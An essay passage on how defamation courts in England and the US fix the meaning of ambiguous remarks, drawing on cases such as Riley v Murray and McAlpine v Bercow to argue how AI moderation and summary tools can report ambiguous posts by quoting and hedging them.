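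## How defamation law fixes the meaning of a remark

An English court hearing a defamation claim ignores the speaker's intention when it decides what the words mean, whereas a criminal court has to consider what a speaker understood before it convicts them of making a threat. Defamation is publishing a statement that damages someone's reputation, and the damage depends on how readers understand it. The court therefore looks for the meaning an ordinary reasonable reader would take from the words.

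Suppose the resident posts, "Ask the official who paid for his new kitchen." Some readers will see an accusation of bribery, and others a joke about the official's rich mother-in-law. If the official sues, proof that the resident meant it as a joke won't settle the meaning, and neither will proof of malice if no reasonable reader would have noticed an accusation.

### The reasonable reader and the single meaning rule

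English judges work from a list of principles in a 2008 case, *Jeynes v News Magazines*, which Lord Kerr (2019) repeated for the UK Supreme Court in *Stocker v Stocker*. The reasonable reader is neither naive nor unduly suspicious. They can read between the lines and may think a little loosely, but aren't "avid for scandal". They read the whole publication and represent the people who would read it.

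Reasonable readers can disagree about what a remark means, but under the single meaning rule the court settles on one meaning and decides the case on that alone. In the early 17th century, judges chose the most inoffensive meaning the words could reasonably have, to discourage lawsuits. Later judges looked for the common understanding of bystanders. In 1968 Lord Justice Diplock accepted that the millions of readers of a popular newspaper would understand an ambiguous passage in different ways, but wrote that "none of this matters". The court still had to find the "one and only meaning" that reasonable readers should have taken from it. Juries used to make that choice, but since a 2013 reform judges have almost always made it alone.

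The best-known criticism of the single meaning rule comes from the Court of Appeal in *Ajinomoto Sweeteners v Asda Stores* (2010). The supermarket Asda sold food labelled "No hidden nasties", with a note that it contained no aspartame, a sweetener made by Ajinomoto. The trial judge found that a substantial number of shoppers would take this to mean that aspartame might be unhealthy, and that a substantial number of others would think only that the food was for people who didn't want aspartame. He applied the rule, chose the harmless meaning, and Ajinomoto lost. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision because Ajinomoto had sued for malicious falsehood, a related action for harm caused by a malicious untruth, and the judges refused to extend the rule to that claim. Lord Justice Sedley called the rule "anomalous, frequently otiose and, where not otiose, unjust", although he had no power to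 abolish it in defamation.

Suppose 1,000 people read the post about the kitchen, and 550 see a joke and 450 see a bribe. If the court settles on the joke, the official gets nothing, although 450 neighbours think he is corrupt. If instead 550 see a bribe and the court settles on that meaning, he gets damages as though all 1,000 did. Lord Justice Rimer, who heard the appeal with Sedley, also noted that the rule could lead to too little or too much compensation, and doubted that any modern court would invent it.

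Asda's barrister defended the rule as a compromise between letting the author's intention decide the meaning, which would greatly favour speakers, and accepting any reasonable meaning, which would greatly favour claimants. Kerr called the rule "a practical, workable solution", because a court has to choose a meaning before it can say whether the words are defamatory. A moderation model that must output one label is in a similar position, but a platform can also record how evenly readers would split and avoid severe sanctions when the split is nearly even.

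### "He tried to strangle me"

In 2012 Nicola Stocker wrote on Facebook that her former husband had tried to strangle her, in an exchange with his new partner. He sued. The trial judge consulted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defined "strangle" as either to kill by squeezing the throat or to constrict the throat painfully. He reasoned that Mr Stocker had succeeded in the second sense, since the police had seen marks on her neck. "Tried" therefore had to refer to the first sense, and the post accused him of attempted murder. The judge found that Mr Stocker had committed at least a common assault, but because this was much less serious than attempted murder, he rejected her defence that the post was true.

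On this reasoning, she would have made a milder accusation by writing "he strangled me", since she was plainly alive. The Supreme Court rejected this approach. People scroll through Facebook quickly and don't take sentences apart, and Kerr thought they would unquestionably have understood that Mr Stocker had grasped her by the throat and applied force. He also asked why, if she had meant attempted murder, she hadn't said so. The listener in Goodman and Frank's model also considers what else the speaker could have said when interpreting the remark about the friend with glasses.

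A language model that works through a policy clause by clause could easily repeat the trial judge's mistake. Each step may look sound and still lead to a reading that nobody scrolling past the post would have reached. Platforms can check for this by asking a few ordinary users what they took a post to mean before showing them the model's reasoning.

### What Sally Bercow's followers knew

What readers know about the speaker counts in deciding what a remark means, although the speaker's intention doesn't. On 2 November 2012 the BBC programme *Newsnight* broadcast a man's claim that a leading Conservative politician from the Thatcher years had sexually abused him when he was a boy in care. The programme didn't name the politician, and the man had identified the wrong person. Two days later Sally Bercow, the wife of the Speaker of the House of Commons, tweeted: "Why is Lord McAlpine trending?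 *Innocent face*". Lord McAlpine, a former Conservative Party treasurer who had retired to Italy, was innocent, and he sued her for libel.

Bercow's lawyers said that she had seen a name on Twitter's list of popular topics and asked a neutral question about it. In *McAlpine v. Bercow*, Mr Justice Tugendhat (2013) held that the tweet meant McAlpine was a paedophile who had abused boys in care. He took the reasonable reader to be one of Bercow's followers, of whom there were over 56,000. She often tweeted about politics, so her followers probably shared that interest and knew about the broadcast and the row over the missing name. They would see no sensible reason for "innocent face" if she simply wanted an answer. They would also know of no other reason for a retired peer to be trending, and would conclude that she had provided "the last piece in the jigsaw". The two sides settled after the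 ruling, as Tomlinson (2013) reports in *Case Law*.

Tugendhat therefore used Bercow's earlier tweets to help decide the meaning, but only as evidence of what her readers knew and were interested in. Supporters of blind reading might accept this use of a speaker's history, because it doesn't depend on a judgement about the speaker's character.

In English law, the natural and ordinary meaning of words is what a reader with general knowledge would take from them. The law also recognises a legal innuendo, which is a meaning that depends on further facts known only to some readers. The claimant must prove those facts and that some readers knew them, and the words defame the claimant only in the minds of those readers. If a few neighbours know that the official recently approved a builder's plans and that the builder also fits kitchens, they will take the resident's question as an accusation,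 even if everyone else takes it as idle gossip. In Bercow's case, Tugendhat found the same meaning whether he treated it as the natural and ordinary meaning or as an innuendo.

He also had to decide what the tweet meant on the day people read it, without hindsight. This would be hard for a current language model, which may have learned in training that the allegation was false and that McAlpine sued. It may be no better at ignoring this knowledge than earlier models were at ignoring party names. A moderator using a model on an old post should at least check whether the model's explanation mentions anything that happened after the post.

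Tugendhat rejected the idea that a court must prefer the milder of two meanings. He wrote that a reader who always chose the milder meaning would be naive, though one who always chose the worse meaning would be avid for scandal.

### When an audience expects exaggeration

In the United States, a defamation claim fails if a reasonable audience would hear the words as opinion or exaggeration instead of fact. A speaker's reputation can help show this. The company that owned the *National Enquirer* paid $150,000 for the rights to the story of Karen McDougal, a former model who said she had had an affair with Donald Trump. On 10 December 2018 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson referred to her without naming her. He said that two women "approached Donald Trump and threatened to ruin his career" unless he paid, and that this sounded like "a classic case of extortion". McDougal sued Fox for slander.

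Judge Vyskocil (2020), a federal judge in New York, dismissed the claim in *McDougal v. Fox News Network*. She accepted Fox's argument that, given Carlson's reputation, any reasonable viewer "arrive[s] with an appropriate amount of skepticism". She also reasoned that courts often treat "extortion" as a figure of speech, especially in political argument, and that Carlson had said he was assuming certain facts "for the sake of argument". As a public figure, McDougal also had to show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Vyskocil held that McDougal hadn't alleged enough to show it, so the claim would have failed even if viewers had taken Carlson literally.

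The argument from reputation works better for the word "extortion" than for the rest of the sentence. If a host calls many things extortion, the word is weak evidence that he is alleging a crime, just as "deal with" is weak evidence of a threat from someone who uses it about the bins. But the claim that two women approached Trump and threatened him is about events, and a habit of exaggeration doesn't make it a figure of speech. The disclaimer doesn't clearly cover that claim either. Carlson asked viewers to assume that Trump's former lawyer, Michael Cohen, had told prosecutors the truth, but by Carlson's own summary, Cohen had said only that he arranged payments to two women who claimed affairs. Carlson then introduced the threats with "Remember the facts of the story. These are undisputed."

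The case against the MSNBC host Rachel Maddow was easier to defend. In July 2019 *The Daily Beast* reported that a journalist at One America News, a conservative channel, was also writing for Sputnik, a Russian state-financed outlet. Maddow told her viewers this, with the article on screen behind her, and added that the channel "really literally is paid Russian propaganda". The channel's owner, Herring Networks, sued and lost. On appeal, Judge Smith (2021), in *Herring Networks v. Maddow*, called the remark "an obvious exaggeration, cushioned within an undisputed news story".

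Maddow's reputation was part of the reasoning here too. Goldman (2021), in *Cable News Shows Are Defamation-Free Zones*, highlights a passage saying that the broad context of her show made viewers more likely to "expect her to use subjective language". But viewers didn't need to know her habits to understand her, because she had just given them the facts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *One America Network's Libel Lawsuit Against Rachel Maddow Rejected by Ninth Circuit* explains the general rule that an opinion clearly based on accurate, stated facts isn't libellous. It quotes a standard legal example in which a man writes that his neighbour must be an alcoholic. On its own, the remark may imply that he knows something damning. If he adds that he has twice seen the neighbour in a deckchair with a drink, readers can judge the opinion for themselves.

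Neither court had evidence of what viewers believed. Herring Networks (2020) complained in its reply brief that the defence relied on false assumptions about what Maddow's audience expected. The company had offered a linguist's report and a clip in which another MSNBC host, Chris Matthews, called the channel "Russian owned", then retracted it after a commercial break. The company argued that if a colleague had taken Maddow literally, a reasonable viewer could too. The appeal court refused to consider this material because Maddow's motion challenged only the legal basis of the complaint. English courts likewise exclude evidence of what individual readers say they understood. These rules keep trials short, but they leave a judge to guess how an audience thinks, whereas a platform can ask people who saw the post.

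### How the Epps case treated the point

Carlson's reputation could have become an issue again when Ray Epps sued Fox. Epps, a Trump supporter, was at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Carlson's show repeatedly suggested that he was a federal agent who had stirred up the crowd, and once displayed "FedEpps" in the style of the FedEx logo. Epps denied working for law enforcement. He later pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct in a restricted area, and Trump's general pardon apparently covered him.

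In *Epps v. Fox News Network*, Fox argued that Carlson's statements were opinions based on disclosed facts. Judge Hall (2026) dismissed the case in May without deciding that point. She assumed that a reasonable viewer had understood Carlson to mean what Epps said he meant, although she found nowhere in the transcripts where anyone stated it as fact. The claim failed because Epps hadn't plausibly alleged that Carlson, or anyone else responsible for the show, knew the story was false or seriously doubted it. An earlier version of the complaint had failed for the same reason in 2024. The case therefore neither supports nor undermines the view that Carlson's reputation made viewers sceptical.

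The advantage of keeping meaning separate from fault is that Hall could accept the most damaging meaning of Carlson's words and still dismiss the claim because of what Carlson knew.

### Does this reward people for exaggerating?

In *Privileging Opinion, Denigrating Discourse*, the legal scholar Clay Calvert argues that the Carlson and Maddow rulings give hosts a reason to exaggerate, because a host known for bluster can more easily make a damaging accusation and then claim that nobody would have believed it. He welcomes the protection the rulings give to political opinion, but wants courts to examine each programme separately instead of presuming that all news talk shows offer opinion.

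The same incentive could exist on a platform, where a user who posts violent jokes every week might build a reputation that would excuse a real threat. Some of Carlson's viewers may also have believed him, and an accusation can do a lot of harm even if only a tenth of a large audience believes it.

The best reply is that ignoring reputation would punish people whose audiences understand them, such as the columnist who suggests poisoning the tea urn, which regular readers know is a joke. Reputation also has limits as a defence. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Fox News Can't Dismiss Dominion's $1.6B Defamation Suit* describes a court's refusal to treat Fox's reports about a voting machine company as mere opinion. In *Newsom v. Fox News Network* (2026), the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a claim against Fox by California's governor, Gavin Newsom.

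Calvert's objection is strongest when a court treats reputation as a reason to take everything a person says less seriously. It is much weaker if the court considers reputation only when interpreting the kind of language the speaker is known for. The columnist's past would then explain a line about poisoning the tea urn, but not a post giving the official's home address and the time he leaves for work.

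### A shared reputation and a private file

In all these cases, information about the speaker affects the meaning because the audience already knows it. Followers knew what Bercow tweeted about, and Fox argued that viewers knew what Carlson was like. By the same reasoning, a fact that no one in the audience knew can't have changed what the words conveyed. The table applies this to "Someone should deal with him on Friday."

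| Information | Who had it when they read the post | Whose understanding it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| The town votes on Friday | The whole town | Everyone's |
| The resident writes a satirical column | Regular readers | Theirs, but not a stranger's |
| The resident once threatened the official in a private message | The official | The official's |
| The resident has three strikes | The platform | No reader's |

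This is an inference from the rules, since no court in these cases had to consider a platform's private file. It also depends on who sees the post. Tugendhat could assume that Bercow's typical reader followed her, but a feed that recommends posts to strangers will show the column to people who have never heard of the columnist. A platform knows roughly how many viewers were followers, and could give the author's reputation less weight when few of them were.

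The distinction is also less simple than the table suggests, because the strikes may be for public posts that the official and many others in town remember. Those posts can affect the remark's meaning even though the strikes can't. A moderator should therefore look for the old posts and ask who saw them, instead of counting the strikes.

A private file may still be evidence of what the resident intended. Someone planning an attack may choose words that seem harmless to everyone else, and only the platform may have the messages that reveal the plan. Ignoring those messages would be reckless. But if the platform uses them to interpret the remark, it is making a claim about the resident's state of mind and should record it as one.

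## How a summary should report an ambiguous remark

Most of the defamation cases above were about descriptions of what somebody had done, but *Riley v Murray* was about a description of what the claimant had said. Riley's remark was ambiguous, and Murray told her followers that it had one meaning. A model summarising an ambiguous remark can easily do the same.

### An egg, a rose and "Good advice"

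In January 2019 the journalist Owen Jones, a prominent Labour supporter, tweeted about an egg thrown at Nick Griffin, the former leader of the far-right British National Party. The solicitor Elizabeth Wiggin quotes his advice in *Rachel Riley v Laura Murray*: "if you don't want eggs thrown at you, don't be a Nazi". On 3 March a man hit Jeremy Corbyn, then the Labour leader, with an egg at a London mosque. Less than three hours later the television presenter Rachel Riley, who had about 625,000 followers, reposted Jones's tweet and added the words "Good advice", an egg, and a red rose, Labour's emblem.

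Riley could have been accusing Jones of hypocrisy, since he had seemed to approve of egg-throwing when he disliked the target. She could also have meant that Corbyn was a Nazi who deserved to be egged, as Griffin had been. The tweet was seen about 1.5 million times, and people who replied read it both ways. One accused her of "condoning violence", and another said that "she highlighted a clear hypocrisy".

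Laura Murray, who worked for Corbyn, replied to Riley that evening and accused her of encouraging violent attacks. She then told two other users that Riley's tweet "implies" that Corbyn was a Nazi and deserved the assault. At 21.03, 23 minutes after the second of those messages, she wrote in a separate tweet to her own followers that Riley "tweets that Corbyn deserves to be violently attacked because he is a Nazi", and called her "as dangerous as she is stupid". Murray didn't include Riley's tweet or link to it, and later testified that she hadn't wanted to "drive additional traffic" to it.

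Riley sued over the 21.03 tweet. At a preliminary hearing in 2020, Mr Justice Nicklin applied the single meaning rule and held that Murray's words accused Riley of publicly stating that Corbyn deserved to be violently attacked. He also held that the accusation was a statement of fact, rejecting Murray's argument that readers would take it as her opinion of what Riley meant. Murray therefore had to prove that the accusation was true.

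### Why the truth defence failed

At the trial, Riley's barrister wanted the judge to give her tweet a single meaning too, and then check Murray's description against that. Murray's barrister said it was enough that some readers had reasonably understood the tweet as Murray did. He relied on a case in which the BBC had called an imam an extremist. The judge in that case had asked only whether a section of the audience would reasonably have taken a given message from the imam's speeches.

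Nicklin (2021), in *Riley -v- Murray (No.2)*, rejected both arguments. He said that Riley's tweet, taken at face value, plainly didn't state that Corbyn deserved to be attacked, but that she clearly hadn't intended people to take it at face value. The replies showed that readers could understand it either way. Giving the tweet a single meaning would have hidden its ambiguity, which was the most important fact about it.

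Murray's description also hid the fact that Riley's remark could be read in more than one way. Nicklin called the description "at best half the story", presented as if it were the full story. Most if not all of the people who responded to Murray's tweet believed that Riley had said what Murray reported. Unless they looked up the original, they could not know that this was one interpretation among others.

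Some people had understood Riley's tweet as Murray did, but Murray didn't write that some people understood it that way. Nicklin thought Murray might well have had a viable defence if she had written that the tweet implied, or was capable of suggesting, that Corbyn deserved to be attacked. Murray had used the word "implies" earlier the same evening. She had also chosen the worst available interpretation, adding that the attack was deserved and that it was violent. Nicklin wrote that if anyone was guilty of "misapplying a single meaning", it was Murray.

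Her other defences failed for related reasons. Nicklin accepted that she was honest, that her tweet concerned a matter of public interest, and that she believed it was in the public interest. But he held that her belief was unreasonable, because not wanting to give Riley more traffic didn't justify depriving readers of the original. He said that if she had included it, her defence of honest opinion would almost certainly have succeeded.

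The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision in August 2022. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Court of Appeal upholds High Court decision*, Lord Justice Warby reasoned that Murray had accused Riley of making an express statement, so she couldn't prove the accusation by showing that Riley's tweet could reasonably be understood to imply something similar. Murray had also read the replies, so she should have realised that the tweet could be read in a much less damaging way.

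The courts never decided what Riley meant. Murray lost even though her interpretation was reasonable and she sincerely believed it. A summarising model can therefore estimate a remark's meaning accurately and still misreport the remark, by presenting its estimate as something the speaker said.

### How Riley's campaigning affected the damages

Nicklin awarded Riley only £10,000, partly because of what people already knew about her. Since September 2018 she had publicly condemned what she saw as antisemitism in Corbyn's Labour Party. Given that campaign, Nicklin said, there was an obvious risk that people would take her tweet to mean that Corbyn deserved to be egged for his views. He was sure she knew about both meanings, called the tweet "provocative, even mischievous", and said she could hardly complain that it had provoked a reaction.

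He also relied on her post the next day, which said Murray had called her dangerous and stupid "for talking about antisemitism". Her tweet was about antisemitism only if it was a comment on Corbyn's politics, not if it was just a joke about Jones's double standards.

This evidence concerned what Riley must have realised about her audience. Nicklin wrote that she "may have intended the first" meaning, the accusation of hypocrisy, so he didn't treat her campaign as proof that she thought Corbyn deserved it. The campaign didn't excuse Murray's description. If Murray had mentioned it alongside the original tweet, readers could have decided for themselves how much it mattered.

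### Is an interpretation always an opinion?

The legal scholar Thomas Bennett (2023), in *Interpretation is opinion*, argues that the case went wrong at the preliminary hearing. He reasons that readers construct the meaning of a text, so any account of what somebody else meant is the writer's own view. He thinks that if he writes that Tom says X, without quotation marks, a reasonable reader will understand X as his interpretation of Tom's words. Academics often write about each other this way. He proposes that, as a general rule, any statement interpreting an earlier statement should count as opinion.

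He also points out that the courts gave Murray's tweet a single meaning while allowing Riley's to have several. Murray lost because she hadn't acknowledged that Riley's words were ambiguous, but the ambiguity of her own words didn't help her. He worries that ordinary social media users, who have never heard of these rules, will be afraid to criticise provocative remarks. He argues that Murray's word "tweets" showed readers where to look, since a quick search was enough to find Riley's account.

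Bennett is right that the law is hard on people who argue online, and his comparison with academic writing is good. But the evidence in this case doesn't support his view of what readers understand, because the people who responded to Murray mostly believed her. The scholars in his example know that their colleagues disagree about how to interpret a famous philosopher, while someone who learns about a tweet from one angry sentence may not know that it can be read another way.

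His argument is weaker still for an AI's summary. Murray's followers could at least see that she was taking sides. A clerk who asks an assistant what four hundred residents said expects an account of what they said, and the words "one resident threatened the official" don't read as a personal view. The honest opinion defence also fails if the defendant didn't hold the opinion. When a model writes the sentence and nobody at the company has read the resident's post, it is hard to say who held that opinion.

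### What American law protects

American law is more lenient toward a publisher who picks one reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous source. In 1961 the US Commission on Civil Rights published a report on police brutality that summarized a lawsuit by James Monroe. He alleged that Chicago police officers led by Frank Pape had broken into his home, made him and his wife stand naked, and hit him. *Time* magazine quoted the summary at length but left out that these were Monroe's allegations, so they looked like the Commission's own findings. Pape sued. The writer and the researcher admitted knowing they had changed the wording, but said they hadn't changed its real meaning.

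In *Time, Inc. v. Pape* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the magazine. The Commission had written that it hadn't determined who was telling the truth, but it had also presented the incidents as "typical cases of police brutality" and based its recommendations on them. The Court decided that *Time* had adopted one of several "possible rational interpretations" of a document that "bristled with ambiguities". As a public official, Pape had to prove actual malice, and a deliberate choice between reasonable interpretations wasn't enough to prove it. The Court added that its decision didn't make the word "alleged" superfluous.

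In 1984 the Supreme Court applied the same idea to a review of loudspeakers. *Consumer Reports* had written that instruments heard through a Bose system "tended to wander about the room", as quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*. The trial court found that the sound only wandered along the wall, as the Federalist Society explains. The Supreme Court protected the reviewer's choice of words because the sound of music is hard to describe in writing.

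Under these rules, Murray would probably have won, because Riley is a public figure, Murray's interpretation was reasonable, and the judge found that she believed it. But under American law that result depends on the publisher's state of mind, not on whether readers were well informed. *Time*'s readers still came away thinking that the Commission had confirmed Monroe's story. The decision rightly protects a magazine from ruin over one missing word, but it is a poor model for writing summaries.

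The protection for interpretations also doesn't cover altered quotations, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's own words. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled this way in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about Janet Malcolm's 1983 *New Yorker* article on the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. The article quoted him as calling himself "an intellectual gigolo", a phrase that appeared nowhere in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. The Court held that an altered quotation counts as false only if the change materially affects the meaning. It also warned that an exact quotation can mislead when taken out of context.

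A developer can enforce part of this rule automatically by checking that every phrase a model puts in quotation marks appears in the source. Checking that the summary includes the necessary context is harder. If the resident wrote "Someone should deal with him on Friday" in reply to a neighbour's question about the vote, a summary that quotes only the resident is misleading even though the quotation is accurate.

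### Does the summary change with the name?

Models could also summarise the same remark differently depending on who made it. Zhou and Tan tested something close to this in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023). They used 157,648 news articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump. They replaced the politician's name with that of Barack Obama, George Bush, or whichever of Trump and Biden the article didn't mention. They then ran the original and altered articles through four summarisation models and compared the summaries.

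One of the models, PreSumm, builds a summary by selecting sentences from the article, and the other three write their own. PreSumm's summaries changed least when the name changed, and ProphetNet's changed most. That makes sense, because a model that selects sentences can only change which ones it picks, while a model that writes its own can also change the wording. This is one reason to prefer quoting an ambiguous remark to paraphrasing it.

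These models are now outdated, and the three that write their own sentences were trained to summarise on news from 2007 to 2015, before either Trump or Biden became president. Replacing the names also makes many articles false, and a good summary might reasonably change if, for example, an article described Obama doing something in 2020 that only a sitting president can do.

The newer experiments with party names and political sources, by Vallejo Vera and Driggers and by Loi, asked models for labels or ratings. A speaker's name can affect a summary in more ways. The model might write that one speaker "warned" and another "threatened", or leave out one speaker's remark and open with the other's.

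Anyone who relies on summaries can test for this with their own model. The clerk's office could take a real thread, change only the name and party on the ambiguous comment, generate twenty summaries of each version, and count how often the summaries include the comment, how often they quote it, and which verb introduces it. If "threatened" appears in twelve summaries under one party's name and two under the other's, the model is using the party to interpret the remark without telling the reader.

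### Lawsuits over AI summaries

People have started suing over what AI summaries say about them, and the best-known cases involve Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. James Keene, whose story as an FBI operative became the television series *Black Bird*, filed an amended complaint in October 2026, after a judge allowed part of his case to proceed in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google stated that he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", although the Wikipedia article did not say this. He also alleges that an AI Overview repeated the statement in June 2026, long after he had complained. His allegations are still unproven.

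Both "according to Wikipedia" and Murray's "tweets that" present the writer's own claim as something the source said. Naming a source makes a summary look more reliable, so a false attribution can be worse than none.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google over false statements by its AI. Google lost its bid to end the case in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content instead of as search results, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). Google is appealing the ruling.

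All of these disputes are about false facts, which are easier to judge than a debatable interpretation of a real remark. But if the Munich court's approach survives the appeal, a company that publishes summaries can't defend itself just by saying that it was passing on what others wrote. A resident whom a summary wrongly accused of making a threat could then treat the accusation as the company's own. In England, the outcome of such a claim might depend, as it did in Murray's case, on whether the summary showed the original words.

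Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a recent study which found that AI Overviews regularly give incorrect information and include facts that their cited sources don't support. When a remark is ambiguous, readers therefore need to see its exact words as well as a link to the source.

### Three summaries of the same comment

Suppose the clerk's assistant reaches the comment "Someone should deal with him on Friday." It could choose one meaning:

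> One resident threatened the official.

Or it could choose the other:

> One resident urged people to vote the official out on Friday.

Both are short and clear, and the clerk doesn't have to do any work. This is the right approach for most comments. If somebody writes "I'm voting against him because of the car park", the assistant should just report that.

An assistant that picks one meaning for an ambiguous remark will sometimes be wrong, even if it always picks the more likely one. Suppose 25 of the four hundred comments are like this one, and each has a 4% chance of being a threat, as in the worked example. On average, one of the 25 is a threat, and if the comments are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is. An assistant that always picks the more likely meaning will report no threats, while one that always picks the worse meaning will falsely accuse about 24 people.

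The assistant could instead quote the comment and say that it is ambiguous:

> One resident wrote, "Someone should deal with him on Friday." This is probably about Friday's vote, but it could be read as a threat.

This is what Nicklin said Murray should have done. The clerk can see what the resident wrote and disagree with the assistant. The quotation also helps when a long discussion goes through several rounds of summarising, as often happens. Qualifications are easy to drop, as Murray dropped "implies", and if each round keeps a qualification 80% of the time, only about half survive three rounds. If the comment itself is still there, a later reader can notice the ambiguity again.

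But mentioning a threat at all can make the clerk suspicious of someone who only wanted people to vote. The word "probably" matters because without it the clerk might think the two meanings were equally likely, and mistake a 4% chance for 50%. Quoting and hedging all four hundred comments would make the summary too long to be useful, so the assistant should do this only for remarks where the clerk might act differently depending on the meaning. It could also write "one resident" instead of the person's name unless the clerk needs it, which would do much less harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

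The assistant could also add what the resident has said before:

> One resident wrote, "Someone should deal with him on Friday." This could be read as a reference to Friday's vote or as a threat. On Tuesday, the same account posted, "Bring a neighbour on Friday, turnout decides this."

Citing Tuesday's post gives the clerk the best evidence about what Friday's comment means, and keeping the two separate lets the clerk see how much of the interpretation depends on the earlier post. If the assistant had relied on Tuesday's post without mentioning it and written that the resident was calling for votes, it would probably have been right, but nobody could have checked. The summary says "the same account" because the assistant doesn't know who was typing.

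The earlier post could also point the other way:

> On Tuesday, the same account posted a photograph of the official's front door.

The clerk would want to know this. But putting the two posts next to each other implies an accusation, and the resident might have had an innocent reason for posting, such as to complain about the official's new porch. The assistant should quote the caption of Tuesday's post, if it had one, and say how many other posts about the official it found.

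If the assistant adds a resident's old posts, a clerk who asked what people thought about the official also gets a small file on that resident, who may not expect the town hall to collect such things. The assistant should therefore add only public posts that bear on the ambiguous remark, with their dates, and leave out strikes, party membership and nationality.

By default, the assistant should quote the comment and say that its meaning is unclear. It should add an earlier post if that post concerns the same official and would noticeably change what a careful reader thinks, whether it makes the resident look better or worse. It should choose a single meaning only when the alternative is too unlikely or too trivial to affect what the clerk does.

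None of these versions is a good way to raise an alarm, because the clerk might not open the summary until Monday. If the photograph makes a threat likely enough to need a person's attention, the assistant should send the original posts to someone responsible straight away, whatever it writes in the summary. In less urgent cases the clerk can ask the resident what the comment meant, but only if the summary shows that it was ambiguous.
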